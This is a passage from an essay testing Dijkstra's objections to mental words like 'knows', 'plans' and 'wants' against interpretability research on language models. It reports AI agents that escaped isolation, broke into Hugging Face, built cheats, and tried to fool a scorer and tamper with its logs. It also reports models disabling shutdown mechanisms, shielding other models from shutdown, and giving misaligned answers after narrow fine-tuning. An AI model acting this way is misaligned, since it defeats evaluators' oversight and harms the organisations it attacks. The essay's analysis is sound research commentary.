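Running the network on all 16,777,216 lists requires no understanding of how it works, but this was feasible only for lists of up to four numbers. The proofs that take less computation rely on the method the researchers had found. For instance, they could show that if a network is right on certain simple lists, it is also right on a more varied list made up of the same numbers. As with the colours on Dijkstra's chessboard, somebody had to find a structure before a short argument could cover a huge number of cases. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally needed more understanding, as Dijkstra would have expected.

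Proofs that take less computation establish less because they have to assume the worst about whatever nobody has explained. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues replaced several parts of the calculation with simpler approximations. Each approximation was close, but they had to allow for the small errors all adding up in the worst way, so their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. One type of proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003% for networks that are right more than 99.9% of the time. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up. If so, some true statements about networks may have no short proof.

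Even the good proofs are weaker than those Dijkstra had in mind. A system proven to be at least 95.31% accurate could still get nearly 800,000 lists wrong, while the proof about the summing loop shows that it never gets one wrong.

These methods are still far from being able to handle a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) points out that people had to write earlier proofs by hand for each network and task. It describes how to construct proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to break the first network's activity down into features. But the errors are still too large for a useful guarantee about a whole model, and the paper's main experiments used a model with only 33 million weights. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained guarantees for small language models one layer at a time, because the programs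 that check such claims can't yet handle a full model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) predicts that this will improve, because the size of the networks these programs can check is growing quickly.

Explanations that fall short of proof are also hard to get. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most methods for finding the relevant part of a network explain how it produces a single token (a word or part of one). Behaviour that extends over many tokens, such as carrying out a plan, is still difficult to explain.

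This weakens Dijkstra's main argument against mental words. He wanted programmers to stop thinking about what happens when a program runs because they had a better method, which nobody yet has for language models. Researchers run the model, watch what it does, change something and run it again, and a mental word that encourages this isn't keeping them from a proof. If somebody finds a way to read the weights of a large model as Yip and colleagues read one small layer, his argument will regain much of its force.

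### Nothing exact to prove

Even someone who could read the weights would need a specification to prove that a network is correct. The small networks were easy to specify because everybody agrees on what the largest of four numbers is. The developers of a language model have a training objective, written guidelines for its behaviour and collections of tests, each of which partly specifies what the model should do.

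A training objective is exact, but it covers only the training data. Early in training, the adding network had in effect memorised about 3,800 answers, so it got every pair in the training data right and most other pairs wrong. It took about 10,000 passes through the data before it could add. A rule that steadily shrinks the weights brought about the change, though the rule has nothing to do with addition. Without this rule or something similar, Nanda and colleagues' networks never got beyond memorising.

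A language model is first trained to predict the next token of existing text. It can do this well by repeating a popular misconception wherever people would have written it. Later training favours answers that people rate highly, and people can rate a wrong answer highly.

Guidelines come closer to what developers want, but they aren't exact. Suppose a guideline requires a model to be honest without being tactless, and a user asks for its opinion of a bad poem. Two careful readers could disagree about whether "It has some lovely images" complies, and no proof can settle that. "Honest" is also a mental word. A person is dishonest if she says something she believes is false, so applying the guideline requires knowing what the model believes. McCarthy's conditions for belief were too vague for a proof, and nobody has replaced them with exact conditions that everyone accepts for language models.

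Tests are exact, and they can cover things people care about. But Dijkstra compared software engineers to alchemists because they devoutly quoted the remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, then went back to refining their tests. The comparison is too harsh if the tests are meant to give an estimate. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, it will probably get between 93% and 97% of similar questions right. That is enough for many purposes, but not if one wrong answer in a million could be disastrous or if users ask questions unlike those in the test.

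Dijkstra's firewall between whether people like a machine and whether it is correct largely fails for a language model. If a user is annoyed by a refusal, developers may be unable to tell whether the model made an error or did what their guidelines require.

When a language model has no specification, engineers can sometimes specify its output instead. If the model writes a program and a proof, somebody can check both against a specification without knowing anything about the model's weights. But most of what people ask of a chatbot has no such specification either.

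### One bit and one weight

In 1988 Dijkstra also argued that people misjudge computers because their intuition comes from devices in which small changes have small effects. If a violinist misplaces a finger slightly, the note is slightly out of tune. A hammer that works on the smallest and the largest nails will work on those in between. But changing a single bit of a program can have "the most drastic consequences". He thought people see themselves as devices of the familiar kind, so describing a program as a person leads them to expect small changes to it to have small effects.

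The size of a change to a program is no guide to how much it will affect the result. In the summing loop, for example, if the programmer types `==` instead of `!=`, the loop ends before it has added anything, and the total for the list 4, 7, 1 is 0 instead of 12.

Training a network would be impossible if this were true of weights. In the example with one weight, each increase in `w` brought the output closer to 6, so the remaining error was a good guide to the size of the next step. It would have been useless if a tiny increase in `w` could have changed the output by any amount. Developers can train large networks, too, only because a slight change in the weights usually changes the output slightly, and in a way they can calculate.

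Sometimes a network seems to change abruptly because its test results improve suddenly, even though its weights have been changing slowly all along. The adding network did badly on new pairs for thousands of passes through the data and then quickly became almost perfect. Nanda and colleagues found that the method with the circle had developed gradually between about pass 1,400 and about pass 9,400. The results on new pairs improved only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded.

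Dijkstra's premise that changing a single bit can have drastic consequences is still true of how a computer stores a weight. If the weight is 0.5 in the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping one particular bit near the front turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38. But training adds small amounts to weights rather than flipping their bits at random, so the premise is mostly false of how training changes them.

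One exception, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, is the "super weight", a single weight whose deletion can destroy a language model's ability to produce text. *The "Super Weight"*, by Apple's researchers, gives the example of Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. The model completes a sentence sensibly before the deletion and produces gibberish after it.

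Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model would be just as uncertain. When they set the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in OLMo-7B to zero, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. The other four models for which they used published weights also collapsed. On a multiple-choice test, however, OLMo-7B's score dropped only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so anyone relying on that test would have badly underestimated the damage.

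In five further models, deleting weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not every language model depends on super weights. But in those models they picked the weights by size alone, unlike Yu and colleagues, so they may have deleted the wrong ones.

These results contradict the idea that a tiny part of a network can have only a tiny effect. They don't contradict the idea behind training, which is that a small enough change to a weight has a small effect. Super weights are unusually important, and setting one to zero is a large change to its value. Changing it by a millionth would presumably do very little. Dijkstra treated the two ideas as one, which he could do for programs because `!=` can't be changed by a millionth.

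A person's sense of which changes are minor is unreliable for learned systems too, though not for the reason Dijkstra gave. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed 30% to 50% of a model's weights without having to retrain it. In their own experiment, they trained only the 4,096 largest weights in a smaller model, which seems a sensible way to improve it with little computation. Its accuracy fell from about 61% to 26%, and guessing would have given 25%. When they instead trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer, accuracy rose to 64%.

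### Trained on what people wrote

When Dijkstra warned about the connotations of mental words, he assumed that any likeness between a person and a thing is negligible, which was usually true of the programs of his day. A booking program that "believes" a seat is taken has stored one value, and the listener supplies everything else the word suggests.

He also thought artificial intelligence was popular in America because computers are less frightening when people use them only to simulate something familiar. He found the effort to mimic the human mind rather silly and said he would prefer to mimic something better.

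Dijkstra thought it silly to use machines to mimic the human mind, but developers of language models have done roughly that, which affects his argument. They train a model to predict what people wrote, so its output picks up the regularities in human writing. When members of the Dutch academy saw the two halves of a dividing amoeba as struggling to separate, the resemblance to people was accidental, whereas a model's text resembles human text because training made billions of adjustments to bring it closer.

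When a customer complains a second time about the same mistake, the people who answer tend to apologise more than they did the first time, and a language model will probably do so too. Someone who predicts this by imagining an embarrassed clerk will usually be right, because embarrassed clerks wrote some of the text the model learned from.

However, the model resembles what people write, and much of that depends on things the model doesn't have. It may write that it is tired after a long conversation, because people do. Someone who took this literally might leave it alone for an hour, but the break gives no reason to expect better answers, because neither the weights nor the text of the conversation changes.

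The adding network gives the same answers as a person who has learned to add, because its developers trained it on correct answers. But similar outputs are weak evidence of similar methods, both here and in language models. A person who adds 68 and 57 carries a 1, and people often make mistakes when carrying. Nothing in the network's circle method corresponds to carrying, so "it adds" describes the results well but doesn't help much in predicting the mistakes.

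The warning against anthropomorphic talk still applies to systems nobody wrote, but it no longer justifies rejecting every analogy in advance. Some associations of a mental word now lead to good predictions and others to bad ones, and only experiments can show which are which.

### Who made the error

Dijkstra wanted to replace the word "bug" with "error" because the programmer had made the mistake. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

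A Fortune headline that month called this a "rogue AI attack", and another in September reported that OpenAI's agents had "escaped" a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three real organisations during tests, which accounts of the incident call "misconfigured".

"Rogue" is much like "bug", a word Dijkstra disliked. It suggests someone who has broken with his superiors, and makes them look like victims. "Misconfigured" is closer to "error", because people choose configurations. Naming the people who chose the configuration would bring the description closer still.

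Saying that agents "escaped" still leaves room to blame the people who were supposed to contain them. When a tiger escapes from a zoo, people ask who left the cage open. But the word also implies that the agents wanted freedom, which may be wrong. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mostly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. An engineer would learn more from the Press Trust of India's September headline, in which an agent "bypasses internet curbs", because it identifies the part that failed.

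Dijkstra's own remedy is hard to apply to trained systems, though. When a programmer starts the summing loop with `k = 1`, one line explains the wrong total, and whoever wrote that line made the error. A bad configuration explains why agents could reach computers outside the test, but not why they broke into them, since a spreadsheet program with the same internet access wouldn't have done so. The tendency to attack came from training, or from the task together with training, and isn't written in any line of code.

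People still made the decisions that led to it. They chose what the training would reward, gave agents a task that involved attacking computers, ran many of them at once and decided how closely to watch them. Each decision may have looked reasonable at the time, and nobody could have predicted the outcome by reading the weights. So perhaps no single person made an error in Dijkstra's sense, which is a mistake that somebody could have avoided by doing the proof.

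People can be responsible for behaviour they didn't write. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite she neither planned nor understood, particularly if she left the gate open. Companies that run agents are in a similar position, and they know much more about how their agents were trained than she does about how her dog was raised.

Dijkstra's concern was honesty, and one can describe such an incident honestly without pretending that somebody wrote the behaviour. The sentence "OpenAI ran agents that could reach outside computers, and they broke into Hugging Face" includes what both the company and the agents did. "Rogue AI attack" leaves out the company, and "misconfigured test" leaves out the break-in. Hou and colleagues found no sign that wording changes how readers rank responsibility, so the choice may matter less for public blame than for engineers who need to look for both causes.

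### New words for machines

In 1988 Dijkstra advised people to approach something radically new like a foreign language that they can't translate into their own. For his introductory course, he proposed renaming the logical values "true" and "false" as "black" and "white", so that students would follow the rules instead of their intuition. He had ended the earlier *The fruits of misunderstanding* by saying that computing must either coin new terms or give old words new meanings, and that the field seemed better at coining new terms for old meanings.

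Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, similarly propose coining words for the concepts that learned systems use. The idea is attractive for something like the method with the circle, because "adding" suggests carrying and "rotating" suggests that something moves. A new word might be better than either.

But coining new words isn't enough to prevent confusion. "Super weight" is only a few years old and already has two meanings. Yu and colleagues introduced it for individual weights that a model can't do without. Subramanian and colleagues also use it for the thousands of largest weights in a model, even though their own results show that size alone doesn't make a weight indispensable. A reader who combines the two papers without noticing the difference will be confused, for reasons unrelated to human connotations.

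Nanda and colleagues' title contains another example, "grokking", the usual name for the adding network's sudden improvement on new pairs. This technical term is also a mental word, since it comes from "grok", which the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for a deep, intuitive kind of understanding. It is misleading because it makes the improvement sound like a moment of insight, when the method had been forming for thousands of passes before the results improved.

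The same paper introduces "restricted loss", the network's error calculated from only the parts of its output that belong to the five values of k. The term has an exact definition and suggests nothing about minds. But it applies only to small networks that do this one task, so it is of little use for describing what a chatbot does.

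## Testing "knows", "plans" and "wants" on language models

Nobody has an exact definition of "wants" for a chatbot, but researchers can test the predictions people make when they use the word. If a model wants to keep running, it should sometimes resist being switched off when a system trying only to finish its task would not. A good test uses a case where the mental word and a plainer description lead to different predictions. Researchers can then change the model's instructions, training or internals and see which prediction holds.

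| Claim | Plainer description | Where the predictions differ |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows whether it has the answer | It reacts to familiar names | A familiar name about which it lacks the facts |
| It plans its rhymes | It looks for a rhyme when it gets to the end of the line | Someone changes the candidate rhyme before the line begins |
| It wants to keep running | It is trying to finish its task | The instructions put shutdown ahead of the task |
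| It has a bad character | It has picked up one bad habit | Questions unrelated to that habit |

These tests can show whether a word helps people predict a model's behaviour. Searle could accept all the results without changing his mind, because they can't show that the model has experiences.

### Familiar names

A chatbot that lacks information about someone may say so, or it may make something up. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for what causes the difference in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Then they searched for features (patterns of internal activity that researchers associate with recognisable content) that were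 active for only one of the two groups.

The best features worked for all four subjects. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

To test whether these features affect the answers, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Without any intervention, it declined to answer some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it produced a made-up answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player.

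The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions added activity about twice as large as the model's own activity at that point.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that features for "can't answer" are active by default in a chat, and that a familiar name suppresses them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku produced an apology stating that it had no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the features for known names and answers, it named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess.

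Lindsey and colleagues also tried strengthening the unknown-name features, but this was not enough to make Haiku decline the same question about Michael Jordan. Their successful interventions needed very strong changes, and they took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

So far, the results fit both the claim that the model knows whether it has the answer and the claim that it reacts to familiar names. A question about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, helps distinguish between these claims. When asked to name one of his papers, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the paper, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently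 name one.

"It recognises the name" fits these two answers better than "it knows whether it has the answer". It is also more useful, because it suggests that we should expect invented answers about people whose names are common in the training data but whose details aren't. One example can't show how often this happens, but it is enough to rule out calling these features knowledge in Halpern and Moses's sense, since the model can be in the "known" state without having the fact.

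Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong. The best one in an earlier Gemma model distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the model didn't help much either. When they asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers leaned towards yes even for unfamiliar names.

### Probes for belief

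A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. For example, they might record this activity for thousands of sentences labelled true or false, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. Even if the probe then works on new sentences, it may not be detecting what the model believes.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two such methods in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024) and concluded that neither could be trusted to detect belief. Probes trained with the first method did well on statements like those in their training data, but badly when the statements contained "not". A probe might, for example, have learned only whether the words in a sentence usually go together. It would then accept both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France".

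The second method needs no labels. It searches for a property that a sentence has exactly when its negation lacks it. Truth is such a property, but being what most people would say roughly qualifies too, and the method provides no way to tell which of the two it has found.

Levinstein and Herrmann objected to the evidence that language models have beliefs, but they didn't conclude that the models have none. They thought it an open question whether any model keeps track of what is true, because doing so might help it predict text. A state that ignores the word "not" would also fail McCarthy's condition that a system's beliefs should be mostly consistent.

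Later results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on negated ones and on question answering, particularly in more capable models, although some models had no consistent pattern for truth. So the trouble with "not" may partly have been a weakness of the earlier models. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that detectors fail on role play and rely on spurious correlations. Role play is also a problem for the concept itself. If a user asks for a scene with a dishonest car dealer, the model has to write false sentences, and it isn't obvious whether a probe should report that the dealer is lying or that the model is doing what the user asked.

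Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would show only that the information is there. The model might never use it.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

Language models produce text one token at a time, but they may still plan ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation. An improvising model writes a line of verse word by word and picks a rhyme only when it gets to the end. A planning model selects the rhyme first and then picks earlier words that lead up to it.

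Lindsey and colleagues, who expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes, gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymes. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

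When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The new line dropped the comparison as well as the rabbit. An improvising model would have had no reason to change the middle of the line. In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", which changed the last word only if they did it at the line break.

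They then added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. Some of these lines lead up to the added word. After a first line about boxes of books, adding "rabbit" produced a line about stories that make the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". In others, the word seems stuck on the end, as when a poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the lines printed as a success ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

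The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The rabbit example is therefore good evidence that a language model can plan a line, but it doesn't show how often models do.

### How far ahead models plan

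Three later studies tried similar experiments on open models. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models and called planning "universal". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found little planning in the couplets written by one family of models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that only one of the models it tested used the line break as Haiku does.

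| Study | Models (billions of weights) | Change made to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from four families (1 to 32) | Push its state at the end of the first line towards another rhyme | The rhyme changes, and so do some of the words before it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 (0.6 to 14) | Replace the features for the rhyming sound | The larger models adopt the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it suit it no better |
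| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 (up to 70) | Swap in the state from a couplet with another rhyme | At the line break, this works only in Gemma-3-27B |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a plan. In most of the models that Maar and colleagues tested, the intervention worked well only at the last word of the first line. If that word is "brick", making the model's state there resemble its state at "pain" is much like changing the word in the prompt. This would also change the rhyme in a model that simply refers to the first line when it generates the rhyming word.

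In a second test, however, Maar and colleagues took a line that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word and gave the model the rest without the first line of the couplet. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. The earlier words in the line must therefore have made that rhyme more likely, even without the first line.

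This is evidence of some preparation, but it may begin only a few words before the rhyme. When the researchers pushed Gemma 2 9B towards words like "rain", it became more likely to end that line with "sun and rain" than with "every trick". The new ending replaces "every" as well as "trick", which is planning, though on a smaller scale than in the rabbit example.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if it has an internal state that makes it produce a particular later word or concept and also makes it choose earlier words that fit. They had Qwen-3 write lines while they pushed it towards a new rhyme, then removed the last word. If the model had been writing towards the new rhyme, these lines should have made that rhyme easier to reach than the original lines did, but they made no difference.

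The same models did plan in a simpler task. The largest one usually continued "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which fits "accountant", while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and turning such features off made "an" less likely.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, just because the two words go together, in which case nothing would deserve to be called a plan. They strengthened those features while holding all the others fixed. The effect on "an" was much weaker, so most of it must normally pass through other features, including some that select the article. This is a plan, but it extends only one word ahead.

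Ma and Rui's results show why it matters whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But swapping the state there had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, the same swap changed the rhyme 63% of the time, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90%. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as big as Gemma.

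They also tried to predict the eighth token ahead in ordinary text, but their probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* likewise concludes that planning isn't universal, since Gemma-2-2B improvised in the poetry task where Haiku had planned. So "plans" is a good description of what Haiku did with the rabbit, but that doesn't justify assuming that a chatbot has worked out its next paragraph. All the models in these experiments are weak by the standards of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improves with size, so larger models may well plan further ahead.

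### Resisting shutdown

"Wants" is harder to test than "plans", because researchers have mostly had to infer it from behaviour. Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave models a simple task in an environment that would shut down before they could finish. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, disabled the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. How often this happened varied widely between models, and the highest rate Palisade reported was 97%.

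A model might resist shutdown because its instructions conflict, even if it doesn't want to survive. It has been told to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and it can't do both.

Google DeepMind's 2025 follow-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested this. The researchers examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted, and traced the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. When they then told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. If the model had wanted to survive, it should still have resisted at least occasionally.

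This is strong evidence against a survival motive in that model and setting. But Palisade also tried wording that put shutdown above every other instruction, and some of OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation for those models. Even so, one of Palisade's researchers agreed with the DeepMind team that the behaviour comes much more from something like a drive to complete tasks than from a general wish to survive.

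One of Palisade's results fits neither explanation well. Models were less likely to allow the shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A model trying to follow the most authoritative instruction should have done the opposite, and a wish to survive would not explain the difference.

A model that resists shutdown because it wants to finish its task should stop resisting once the task is done or another program will finish it, whereas a model that wants to survive should keep resisting even then. Unless somebody runs such tests, "it wants to finish the task" risks explaining no more about the model than laziness explains about Dijkstra's stones.

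Fortune (2026) reports that models in a University of California study acted to protect other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying a protective pattern from human writing, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might feel "something resembling AI solidarity". A model averse to harming others should also protect people and animals, whereas one acting from solidarity should protect only AI systems. If the models are copying, their behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles things people have written about. An experiment that varied who was in danger could help to distinguish these explanations.

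### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research groups tried to teach sign language to apes. According to a well-known anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed "water" because there was water and then "bird" because there was a bird. To tell which, one would need to know how often she produced combinations that made no sense, and an anecdote doesn't include that.

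In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see the same weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as in the ape research. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, so they are unlikely to dismiss the risks. They think the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid these mistakes.

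The complaint about anecdotes applies less to Palisade, which ran thousands of trials for each model on average and varied the wording. But without a theory, even 100,000 trials show only that resistance is common in some models, not whether the models are protecting themselves or their task. DeepMind's much smaller investigation made more progress on that question because it began with two explanations that predicted different results.

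### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raised the question of AI agents' motives outside a planned experiment. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

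The order of events is probably the best evidence for this. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, summarises it in a post with the same title. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task in the evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and some even tried to tamper with its logs. Agents that already had a universal cheat had little use for the answers, but they still lacked a way past the scorer.

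The agents' messages and written reasoning are also evidence, but they need to be interpreted more cautiously. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. That was a plausible description of how people add, but Haiku had used a different method. One group of its features estimated the sum as roughly 92, while another computed that the last digit was 5.

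The agents' reasoning is better evidence than that, since they wrote it before they acted and it could influence what they did. However, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so the record isn't completely reliable.

It is also misleading to talk about what "the agents" wanted as if they all wanted the same thing. About 500 of them never joined the attack, and at least one considered joining but declined because it judged the activity malicious.

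Even if METR is right, "they wanted to understand the scorer" leaves out why. They might have been trying to raise their scores, which would be unsurprising in systems whose training rewards high scores. Or they might have investigated the scorer even with no score at stake. Researchers could test this by telling similar agents, in a properly sealed environment, that nobody will score the run. If these agents lose interest in the scorer, the original ones were probably trying to raise their scores. Researchers could also give another group the scorer's code and see whether they stop investigating once they understand how it works.

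The difference matters more to an engineer than whether "wanted" is the right verb, because hiding the answer keys more carefully would have done little to stop agents that were trying to get past the scorer.

### One bad habit or a bad character

The best case for mental words comes from an experiment whose result surprised many people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, some of them saying that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave no such answers.

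Someone who saw the training as teaching a habit would have expected only insecure code, but someone who saw it as forming a character might have expected other bad behavior too, because a person who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways.

Betley and colleagues also trained a control copy on the same kind of insecure code, but this time the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. This copy did not show the broad misbehaviour. If bad code alone had damaged the model, both copies should have turned out the same. The difference fits a comparison with a person, since someone who writes insecure code for a security teacher is just being helpful.

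The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in more than one model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that narrow training had broad effects, though the results were much worse on some questions than on others.

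*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, offers an explanation for such results. It proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting human writing requires it. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character people talk to. On this view, a training example of secret sabotage is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Training on it shifts the model towards characters who would commit sabotage, and those characters also give nasty answers to other questions.

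Marks and colleagues therefore recommend reasoning about an AI assistant's psychology in human terms, which is nearly the opposite of Dijkstra's advice. They also want developers to add admirable AI characters to the training data, because a model trained mostly on portrayals of treacherous machines has few good ones to imitate.

The strongest support comes from interventions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. "It has taken on a bad character" therefore summarises the model's answers and also helped to describe something inside the model that researchers could change.

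The persona model has weaknesses. It appeared a year after the finding it explains best, so it gets less credit than if it had predicted the result. It is also rather flexible, since a bad character can explain both a language model that misbehaves on every question and one that misbehaves on only some, because many bad people are pleasant most of the time. To be testable, the persona model has to predict which questions will go wrong.

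A plainer explanation is that training produces a broad change more easily than a narrow one. To write flawed code only where the examples call for it, a model has to learn both the harmful behavior and when to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues looked for training that would fit the narrow examples equally well without the broad damage, and found no strong example. They also found that training shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and the unrelated questions.

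Zhang and colleagues could partly predict how a language model would do on particular questions after training, using only its internal activity on those questions beforehand. The persona model needs this kind of advance prediction, but they made theirs without referring to characters. Their result is still compatible with the persona model, in which later training also builds on what the language model learned earlier.

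A result from the Llama experiment suggests that the bad character isn't a single thing. The researchers took the pattern of activity that went with honesty in the original model and added it to the misaligned one. The misaligned model's score on a test of honesty rose from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the version of the method, well above the original model's 56.3%. But its rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Although a bad character can be honest, someone who reasoned from "bad character" would probably have expected dishonesty and misalignment to disappear together.

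### Role play

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommend saying that a chatbot plays a character. This is a middle course between calling the model a person and avoiding mental words altogether. People can say that the character wants, believes or lies in the ordinary sense, as they would of Hamlet, without deciding whether the model does.

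The game of twenty questions illustrates the difference between thinking of an object and playing someone who is thinking of one. A person picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot can answer all the questions without having picked anything. If the user goes back and asks it again to reveal the object, it may name a different one that fits the same answers. Describing the chatbot as playing someone who is thinking of an object avoids leading the user to expect the same object every time, as "it is thinking of an object" would.

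This vocabulary works quite well for wants and statements of belief. For instance, it suggests that a model's apparent wish to survive should depend on the part the prompt gives it, and researchers can check this by changing the prompt. The persona selection model builds on the same idea and adds that training favours one part over the others. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour this account explains, and whether it will remain true as developers do more post-training.

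Role play is less helpful for "knows" and "plans". A prompt can tell a model to play an expert on Michael Batkin's career, but it won't give the model the facts about that career. The "rabbit" feature in Haiku isn't part of any character, since the model would need a rhyme for "grab it" whether it was playing a cheerful poet or a gloomy one.

Role play can also do real harm. For example, a model can disable a shutdown script while playing a part. Shanahan and his colleagues warn that a chatbot that only plays a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person who really had one, if it can send emails or use other tools.
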